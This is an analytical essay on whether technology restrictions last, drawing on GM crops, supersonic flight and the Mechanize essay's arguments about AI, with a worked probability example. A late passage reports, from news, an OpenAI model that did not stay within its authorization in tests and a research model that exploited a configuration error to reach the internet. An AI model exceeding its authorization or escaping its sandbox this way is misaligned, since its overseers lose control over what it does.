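Economists have tried to measure dislike of GM food by asking people what they would pay for food with and without GM ingredients, or by having them bid real money for it. A 2005 review by Jayson Lusk and colleagues combined 57 valuations from 25 studies. People generally valued food without GM ingredients more highly, but the size of the premium depended heavily on who took part, how the researchers asked and which food they offered. A shopper who says she would pay much more to avoid GM cereal may still buy the cheaper box when no researcher is watching. These studies support the view that GM food would sell to many people at a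 discount, but they are weak evidence that it would not sell at all.

British shops came close to running a real test of whether people would buy GM food. From 1996, two supermarket chains sold tomato purée made from GM tomatoes, clearly labelled and cheaper than the ordinary kind. It sold well for more than two years, but sales fell as the public controversy grew, and the shops withdrew it in 1999. Shoppers seem to have become reluctant enough to close the market only late, at about the same time as Europe halted approvals. Both changes followed a wave of alarming news coverage, which could have caused them both.

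Public resistance came before most of the rules in Europe, and before most farmers anywhere had tried the seeds. Paarlberg (2023), in *Sustainable Food and Farming*, considers this order of events decisive. He compares GM crops with the high-yielding wheat and rice of the 1960s, industrial farming and synthetic farm chemicals. Campaigners attacked all four, but they attacked the other three only after farmers had used them successfully and would not give them up. These cases fit the timing explanation for the split between the United States and Europe, but they don't prove it, since there are only four and they were chosen by one author who strongly supports modern farming.

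Labelling rules could then have sustained this reluctance by leading retailers to drop GM food. Labels could also put people off by looking like warnings, but the one good test in the United States found the opposite. Vermont briefly required labels on GM food in 2016, and surveys by Jane Kolodinsky and Jayson Lusk found that opposition to such food fell by 19% there compared with the rest of the country, possibly because the labels reassured people that they were in control. Vermont's labels were plain and the food stayed on the shelves, however, whereas European retailers mostly removed GM ingredients to avoid labelling them. European shoppers therefore seldom have the chance to get used to GM products, or to find out whether a lower price would change their minds.

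The missing quality traits may have mattered more. According to UC Davis, Bennett and others had hoped that products with direct benefits for the public would improve people's opinion of GM crops. The two traits that succeeded mainly help farmers, and most shoppers notice at most a slightly lower price. If restrictions stopped better food from being developed, they also removed the most likely reason for people to change their minds. This feedback is plausible, but nobody has measured it, and the Flavr Savr's losses suggest that pleasing shoppers would not have been enough.

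Public attitudes to GM crops can change. Barbosa and colleagues find moderate to fairly high acceptance in recent surveys in several African and Asian countries, especially when researchers explain the benefits. They also find that attitudes to gene editing have softened somewhat elsewhere. If people's views depend so much on the country, the decade and the product, the reluctance of European shoppers around 2000 does not reliably show how much the technology could have earned over the following 25 years.

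### Two recent openings

A second attempt to sell GM wheat is under way. The Argentine company Bioceres developed a drought-tolerant variety called HB4. Argentina approved it in 2020, but allowed sales only once Brazil, the main buyer of Argentine wheat, had agreed to import it. Brazil agreed in 2021, so export demand again determined whether farmers could plant GM wheat, this time in its favour. Brazil, Paraguay and, in 2024, the United States have also permitted cultivation.

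HB4 wheat offers a fairly modest gain. In Argentine field trials, Barbosa and colleagues report, it yielded about 6% more on average and up to 16% more under drought and heat. On a hectare that normally produces $600 worth of wheat, 6% is $36. If the seed company kept a quarter of that, or $9, the crop would have to cover about 3.5 million hectares for the company to recover the cost of a trait, using Beghin and colleagues' cost figures for GM rules. Argentina alone grows more wheat than that. But farmers have to buy the seed before they know whether the year will be dry, and any discount buyers demanded would quickly reduce the $36 gain.

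It is too early to judge HB4 by the investment that has followed. In the 2022 survey of seed companies, breeding a trait into commercial varieties and testing them widely took six and a half years on average. A company that began this work in the United States after the 2024 decision would finish around 2031. Until then, a small planted area there would be little evidence of HB4's value in that country. Better evidence would be Argentine farmers continuing to pay for the seed after both wet and dry seasons.

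The European Union is also loosening its rules, but only for some plants made with what it calls new genomic techniques, mainly gene editing. The European Commission proposed the change in 2023, and negotiators for the member states and the European Parliament reached a provisional agreement in December 2025. Plants with a limited number of changes that could also have arisen through ordinary breeding would be exempt from most GM rules. Those rules would still cover other plants made with the new techniques, and crops with genes from unrelated species. The old rules still apply in late 2026, and breeders cannot sell anything under the new ones before 2028 because they would have to wait two years after the law entered into force.

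For the plants that qualify, the change resembles the one that Beghin and colleagues modelled, which cuts the revenue needed to break even by about 60%. If approval costs have been holding research back, we should expect smaller firms and public institutes to enter the field and work on crops with smaller markets. *Potential, Challenges, and Threats for the Application of New Breeding Techniques* reports that plant breeders surveyed by their trade association, Euroseeds, named the cost, delay and uncertainty of GM regulation among the main limits on their use of new methods. Because breeders had an obvious interest in giving that answer, their spending after 2028 will be better evidence than the survey.

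A weak response to the lighter rules would be harder to interpret. The agreement keeps gene-edited plants that tolerate weedkillers or produce known insecticides under the GM rules, so the lighter rules exclude the only two traits with a long record of profit. European breeders who export must also consider what their customers' governments allow. But Paarlberg expects gene-edited crops to spread more easily than GM crops did because they are cheaper to develop, harder for governments to detect and less frightening to consumers.

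Announcements will be a poor measure of whether these plants succeed or fail. A report published by BAFU, the Swiss environment office, lists plants made with the new techniques that are being grown or developed. Since 2025 its researchers have asked organizations in Canada, the United States, Argentina and Japan for information, because it is often unclear from public sources whether anyone is growing and selling a plant.

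## What the ambiguity does to predictions about AI

According to the demand-pull argument, past restrictions lasted only where the technology was worth little, and AI is worth a great deal, so restrictions on AI will not last.

The argument works only if "worth" means the same thing in both premises. People judge supersonic flight and GM crops by what they earned under restriction, but they judge AI by what it earns in a market that is still almost entirely open, and many add what they expect it to earn later. The argument also requires that the restrictions lasted because the technologies were worth little. If the restrictions instead reduced the earnings, AI's high earnings are what we should expect of a technology that no government has severely restricted, and they don't show that a severe restriction would fail.

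### The Mechanize essay

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) make a more careful version of the argument in *The future of AI is already written*. They wrote the essay, which ends with a job advertisement, for Mechanize. Mechanize wants to automate the whole economy, so it has an interest in the conclusion.

They argue that physical constraints and economic incentives largely fix which technologies people develop, and in what order. Part of their evidence is that inventors often reach the same idea independently. Charles Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France each discovered the modern way to smelt aluminium in 1886. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876. They think AI developed just as promptly. They estimate that the computing power needed to train a model like GPT-4 became available around 2020,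 and OpenAI trained GPT-4 two years later.

The essay explains why some restrictions last by looking at substitutes, not past revenue. In its account, nuclear energy was easy to restrict because coal, oil, gas and dams do the same job at nearly the same cost. Nuclear weapons are a better test because nothing else is nearly as powerful, and many countries built them despite international efforts to stop their spread. The essay lists other restrictions that failed. Britain banned exports of industrial machinery in the early 19th century, but smugglers took the designs abroad. American controls on strong encryption in the 1990s collapsed within five years as the software spread online.

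Barnett and colleagues accept that human cloning looks like a counterexample, but reply that it would take many decades to give anyone a competitive advantage and has been feasible for only about one human generation. They conclude that attempts to prevent a technology will fail when it offers "quick, overwhelming economic or military advantages". They think AI will offer such advantages because machines could in principle perform any task, and a country that refused to use them would soon fall far behind.

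The Mechanize essay also allows that governments may be able to delay a technology or regulate its use. It sets no limit on the delay, so it is compatible with quite a long slowdown. The overland ban on supersonic flight has lasted 53 years and could still be called a delay. Many people who want to slow AI are asking for a much shorter one. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has urged the whole industry to slow down. Moran (2026), in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*, quotes his view that "even an extra year or two" of safety research could greatly reduce the risk. The essay does not imply that a slowdown of that length would fail.

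### Which claims reverse causation affects

The explanation most vulnerable to this ambiguity is that nuclear power stayed restricted because coal and gas were nearly as cheap. That comparison depends on what a reactor costs, and regulation raised that cost substantially in the United States, though probably not tenfold. Under lighter rules, nuclear power might have been clearly cheaper than coal, in which case the restriction survived even though the substitutes were worse.

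Restriction can also improve the substitutes. If a government discourages reactors, engineers and investors work on gas turbines and solar panels instead, and those get better. Decades later, an observer finds good substitutes and concludes that the country never gave up much.

This ambiguity affects the explanation of cloning much less. The claim that cloning has little immediate value rests on how long a child takes to grow up, which doesn't depend on the law. We can tell without sales figures from a legal cloning industry that an investor would wait at least twenty years for a return.

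Restriction did not make nuclear weapons or encryption worthless, so reverse causation in its usual form does not affect those examples. But a technology may also look overwhelmingly valuable today because a restriction on it failed. Online shops and banks now depend on strong encryption, but they developed mostly after the American controls on it had weakened. If the controls had held, people might think of encryption as a specialized product for governments and a few large companies. A defender of the essay who uses encryption as evidence should show how valuable it looked while the controls were in force. Nuclear weapons pass this test because every government could see their power in 1945.

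Barnett and colleagues base their forecast of AI's productivity on what machines might be able to do, not on what restricted technologies earned. Even if reverse causation undermined all their examples of lasting restrictions, AI could still offer an overwhelming advantage. But they would have less evidence that a large advantage distinguishes the restrictions that failed from the ones that lasted.

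The simultaneous inventions are also unaffected, but they are less relevant than they seem. They show that the telephone would have been invented even if Bell had been stopped, but not what would have happened if Bell, Gray and everyone else had faced the same rule.

### Replies from Maas and Drago

In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), Matthijs Maas argues that people underestimate how often societies have held back from powerful technologies. He lists dozens that governments or inventors delayed, abandoned or never built, including radiological weapons, nuclear-powered aircraft and a Soviet forerunner of the internet. Maas wrote before the Mechanize essay was published, so he answers the general argument, not that essay.

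His figures on nuclear weapons bear on the example that Barnett and colleagues consider the true test. Governments started or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them, so individual countries have often declined a weapon with no real substitute. But some of those countries had the protection of a nuclear-armed ally, which is a partial substitute, and none of the leading powers gave the weapon up. A slowdown in AI would need restraint from the few countries able to train the most advanced models, and the countries that abandoned their nuclear programmes are an imperfect guide to how those few would act.

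Another of Maas's cases is almost pure reverse causation. He writes that people in England left mechanized sawmills undeveloped for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. An economist who judged the technology by its English earnings in that period would have called it worthless, but investors' belief in a ban was apparently enough to keep it from earning anything.

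Maas also notes that when a government gives up a technology because of its risks, later observers tend to assume that the technology would never have worked and that the government knew it, which makes restraint look rarer than it was. But he agrees that some governments did stop because a project seemed unworkable or too expensive. His list is therefore better evidence that restraint happens than that it happens when the stakes are high. For example, the physicist Edward Teller planned a 10-gigaton bomb that nobody built. It would have been enormously powerful but would have had few uses.

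In the Verfassungsblog essay, Maas notes that past restraint was easier when a technology had a long and uncertain path to completion with "no intermediate profitable use cases", when a single institution controlled the work, or when the public disliked it. He judges these features absent or weaker in AI.

Drago's *Technocalvinism* (2025) replied to the Mechanize essay three weeks after it appeared. Drago co-founded Workshop Labs, which is developing AI that acts for individual people, so he has a commercial interest in the answer. His main objection is that nobody could prove the essay wrong. If people build a technology early, the essay's defenders can say it offered a decisive advantage, and if people leave it unbuilt, the defenders can say it didn't. They would then be judging each technology's usefulness from the same record that usefulness is supposed to explain.

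The objection is fair, and it closely resembles the problem of inferring a restricted technology's value from its earnings, because in both cases an observer judges what a technology was worth by what happened to it. But the essay's claim could be restated so that people can test it. Someone would have to estimate the advantage beforehand, without knowing whether the restriction held, and say how long a delay would count as failure.

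Drago also points out that the essay starts by discussing nearly all technologies but ends by discussing only those that offer a decisive advantage. The essay includes the wheel among the technologies that separate civilizations developed. But Mesoamerican societies put wheels on toys and never on carts, even though the Maya built long paved roads. Historians often attribute this to a lack of suitable animals, but Drago answers that handcarts and wheelbarrows don't need them.

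His example of renewable energy is more useful for policy. Wind and solar power once cost far more than coal, and governments subsidized them for years until they could compete. A good substitute for coal therefore existed partly because governments chose to support it. If restrictions last more easily where substitutes exist, a government that wants a lasting restriction can pay to develop a substitute. Drago hopes that AI tools that assist workers could substitute for AI that replaces them. Barnett and colleagues expect full automation to be much more competitive in the long run, because one worker can use only so many tools while a company can run any number of machines. Neither side has much evidence yet about the systems it is comparing.

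### How far two cases should move a forecast

Suppose a forecaster gives even odds to the claim that a technology's value determines whether a restriction on it lasts. She then examines two restrictions that have lasted for decades and finds that both technologies earn little. The probabilities below are invented, but they show how much her conclusion depends on whether the restrictions themselves kept earnings low.

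If value decides, nearly every technology under a lasting restriction should earn little, so she gives that finding a probability of 0.9. If value does not decide, lasting restrictions will cover valuable and worthless technologies alike, and she gives it a probability of 0.3. Each case is then three times as likely if value decides. If the two cases are independent, she multiplies her odds by three twice:

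odds = 1 × (0.9 / 0.3)² = 9

Odds of nine to one are a probability of 90%. Two cases have taken her from complete uncertainty to near confidence.

Now suppose she realizes that a restriction itself depresses earnings, so that most technologies under a long one will earn little even if value does not decide. She raises the 0.3 to 0.85:

odds = 1 × (0.9 / 0.85)² = 1.12

That is a probability of about 53%, barely above the 50% she started with. Strictly, she should also raise the 0.9, since a restriction lowers earnings whichever claim is true. If it turns about four in five high earners into low earners, the 0.3 becomes roughly 0.85 and the 0.9 becomes roughly 0.98. The result is then 57%, still a small change.

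This table keeps the 0.9 fixed and varies the other probability.

| Chance of low earnings if value does not decide | Belief after 2 cases | Belief after 10 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 90% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.5 | 76% | 99.7% |
| 0.7 | 62% | 93% |
| 0.85 | 53% | 64% |

When restrictions strongly depress earnings, adding more cases helps the forecaster little. In the bottom row, she would need 39 independent cases to reach the 90% that she reached with two in the top row.

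The real cases probably belong in different rows, because the overland ban may have eliminated most of the market for supersonic airliners, while bans on GM maize seem to have cost European farmers fairly little. The calculation also assumes that nobody chose the cases for their low earnings. If someone did, the low earnings are no evidence either way, and the forecaster should stay at 50%.

Discounting the cases does not make them evidence that a slowdown of AI would last. The two cases should barely change a forecaster's estimate. With the figures in the bottom row, a forecaster who began at 20% would end at 22%, and one who began at 80% would end at 82%. Showing that restrictions can withstand high value would require a restriction that survived even though an identifiable firm could have gained a lot from its repeal. Neither supersonic flight nor GM crops clearly meets that test.

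The 53% is the probability of a general claim about what makes restrictions last, not the probability that a restriction on AI would fail. Even if the claim is false, such a restriction could collapse because officials cannot detect violations or a new government dislikes it. If the claim is true, whether the restriction lasts still depends on how valuable AI turns out to be.

### AI had customers first

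Unlike both technologies, AI was being sold widely before any government restricted it severely. This helps the demand-pull prediction, because no ban is suppressing AI's revenue. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had revenue of $41 million in 2023 and $4.59 billion in 2025, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026). Moran reports that it took in $33.2 billion in the nine months to September 30, 2026. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had revenue of $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to an unnamed source in The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026), which also warns that the two companies have counted revenue differently.

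AI revenue is large even compared with generous estimates of what GM seeds and supersonic airliners could have earned. Seed suppliers might collect about $14 billion a year if every government with a GM ban repealed it. Selling 470 supersonic airliners at $200 million each would bring in $94 billion over many years. Anthropic and OpenAI together took in about $27 billion in three months. Even if restrictions caused most of the low earnings in both older cases, AI would still be the more valuable technology. But because AI earns so much more, neither case can show whether a restriction would hold against an industry of its size.

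Revenue overstates what the companies keep. Anthropic made an operating loss of $693 million in the first half of 2026. Its reported net loss of $80.7 billion came mostly from accounting charges that grew because the company had become more valuable. Revenue can also understate the benefit to customers, who presumably expect to gain more than they pay.

Timing also favours the AI industry, as it favoured American seed companies over European ones. Drago notes that OpenAI began as a nonprofit whose donors expected no return. A restriction on advanced AI would have met little commercial opposition ten years ago, but in 2026 it would face companies with tens of billions of dollars in revenue and thousands of business customers who have built their work around the products.

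A company with the means to fight a restriction will not necessarily do so. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports that when Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026, Amodei promised that it would "pace the training and deployment of AI systems" and would not bend to business pressure. He made this promise on the day the company raised a record sum, before it had to sacrifice anything to keep it. The company's filing for investors also makes a weaker commitment. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads it as saying that Anthropic will admit outside evaluators but will otherwise slow down only if the whole industry does.

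That condition makes commercial sense because a company that slows down alone loses customers to its rivals, while a rule that binds everyone leaves competitors' positions roughly unchanged. Under the demand-pull prediction, the affected companies oppose a restriction, but a company that worries about the risks may want a rule that it would never follow alone.

### Models that nobody has trained

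The restriction most often proposed for AI is a halt to training more advanced models, not a ban on using existing ones. Training is the long, expensive computation that creates a model, and a company can sell access to the finished model for years. A halt could therefore leave current revenue intact while preventing products that have no customers yet.

Present revenue is a poor measure of what such a halt would cost. Suppose the industry earns $100 billion a year in revenue from existing models, and the next generation would raise that to $160 billion but cost $25 billion a year to train. A halt then costs the companies $35 billion a year, which is all they would gain from repeal. If the next generation could instead do most office work and raise revenue to $1 trillion for the same training cost, the halt would cost them $875 billion a year. In both cases, their revenue under the halt would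 be $100 billion a year.

Models that nobody has trained pose the same problem as supersonic airliners that nobody built. We can observe what existing models earn, but we need to know how much value new ones would add. After a ten-year halt, someone could look at the industry's steady revenue and conclude that better models would not have added much. That would again reverse cause and effect, even though AI had plenty of customers before the halt.

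The substitutes argument also applies to a halt on training new AI models, in a way that Barnett and colleagues do not discuss. The closest substitute for a new model is the best existing one. If new models are only slightly better, most customers can manage without them, and by the essay's reasoning a halt should be fairly easy to sustain. If new models can replace entire workforces, existing models are no substitute and the pressure to resume training will be intense.

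OpenAI's sales in late 2026 suggest that the added value of a new model varies a good deal. Sales surged after the launch of GPT-6 in September, then stalled after a lukewarm response to GPT-6.2, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026). At the end of November, OpenAI's annualized revenue, which projects yearly sales from current business, was about $50 billion, roughly the same as two months earlier. But OpenAI had also cut prices, and it competes with Anthropic for many of the same customers. Some of the surge may have been business taken from rivals, which would add nothing to the industry's total, and companies wouldn't lose customers to newer models if none of them could train one.

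In September 2026, Reuters reported, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorized to do. OpenAI kept selling its existing models, but its accounts cannot show what customers would have paid for the unreleased one.

Also in September, one of OpenAI's research models exploited a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models, strengthened its security and resumed on October 1, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the pause lasted 11 days. It came at the end of a quarter in which revenue rose by nearly 50%.

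The pause was too short to test what a long halt would do to sales. It is also weak evidence about how long a law would last, because OpenAI itself decided when to stop and when its systems were secure enough to start again. The quick return to training could be a sign of commercial pressure, which would support the demand-pull prediction, but the company would also have returned quickly if it had simply fixed the problem.

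### Acting on expected value

The main counterargument, which the small feedback model left out, is that people can defend a product before it has customers. Investors can fight for profits they expect, and governments can protect a technology because they expect it to matter in a war.

Investors in AI are paying for more than current sales. Anthropic's market value reached about $2 trillion on its first day of trading. Its third-quarter revenue was about $17 billion, or $68 billion a year at that rate, so its market value was nearly 30 times its annual revenue. If investors would pay five times revenue for an AI company that could never train a better model, existing sales would justify about $340 billion, roughly a sixth of Anthropic's market value. Selling existing models to more customers could justify some of the rest, but a permanent halt to training better models would probably destroy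 a large part of it.

The companies have also signed contracts that assume rapid growth. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. OpenAI has committed to about $750 billion by the end of the decade, according to Hindustan Times. That is 15 years of revenue at the November rate. A halt to training would leave both companies, and the firms that build their data centres, with far more capacity on order than they could easily pay for, so they would have a strong reason to oppose it even if they lost no existing customers. Neither supersonic flight nor GM crops had investors with so much to lose before the product existed.

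Governments have acted on expected value too. The United States built the atomic bomb before anyone had seen one work. Drago cites the Moon landings as a case where a government developed technology well ahead of what ordinary economic incentives would have supported. Barnett and colleagues' argument is strongest here, because a government that expects advanced AI to decide future wars may refuse to halt training, regardless of what the companies want or what existing models earn.

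But expectations are less stable than revenue. In October 2026 some investors cut their valuation of Anthropic from about $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion within a week, according to *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* (2026). A month later its market value was back near $2 trillion. The American supersonic airliner was also expected to be valuable, and Congress still ended the programme.

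High expectations can also strengthen the case for a restriction. Investors value future models because they expect them to be extremely capable, and Amodei wants more time to make them safe for the same reason. A government that shares this expectation has reason to train such models before its rivals do, but also to fear what happens if anyone trains them. Its choice will depend partly on whether it believes other governments would stop too. Maas thinks an agreement to stop would be difficult for AI, which lacks many of the features that allowed countries to coordinate bans on particular weapons.
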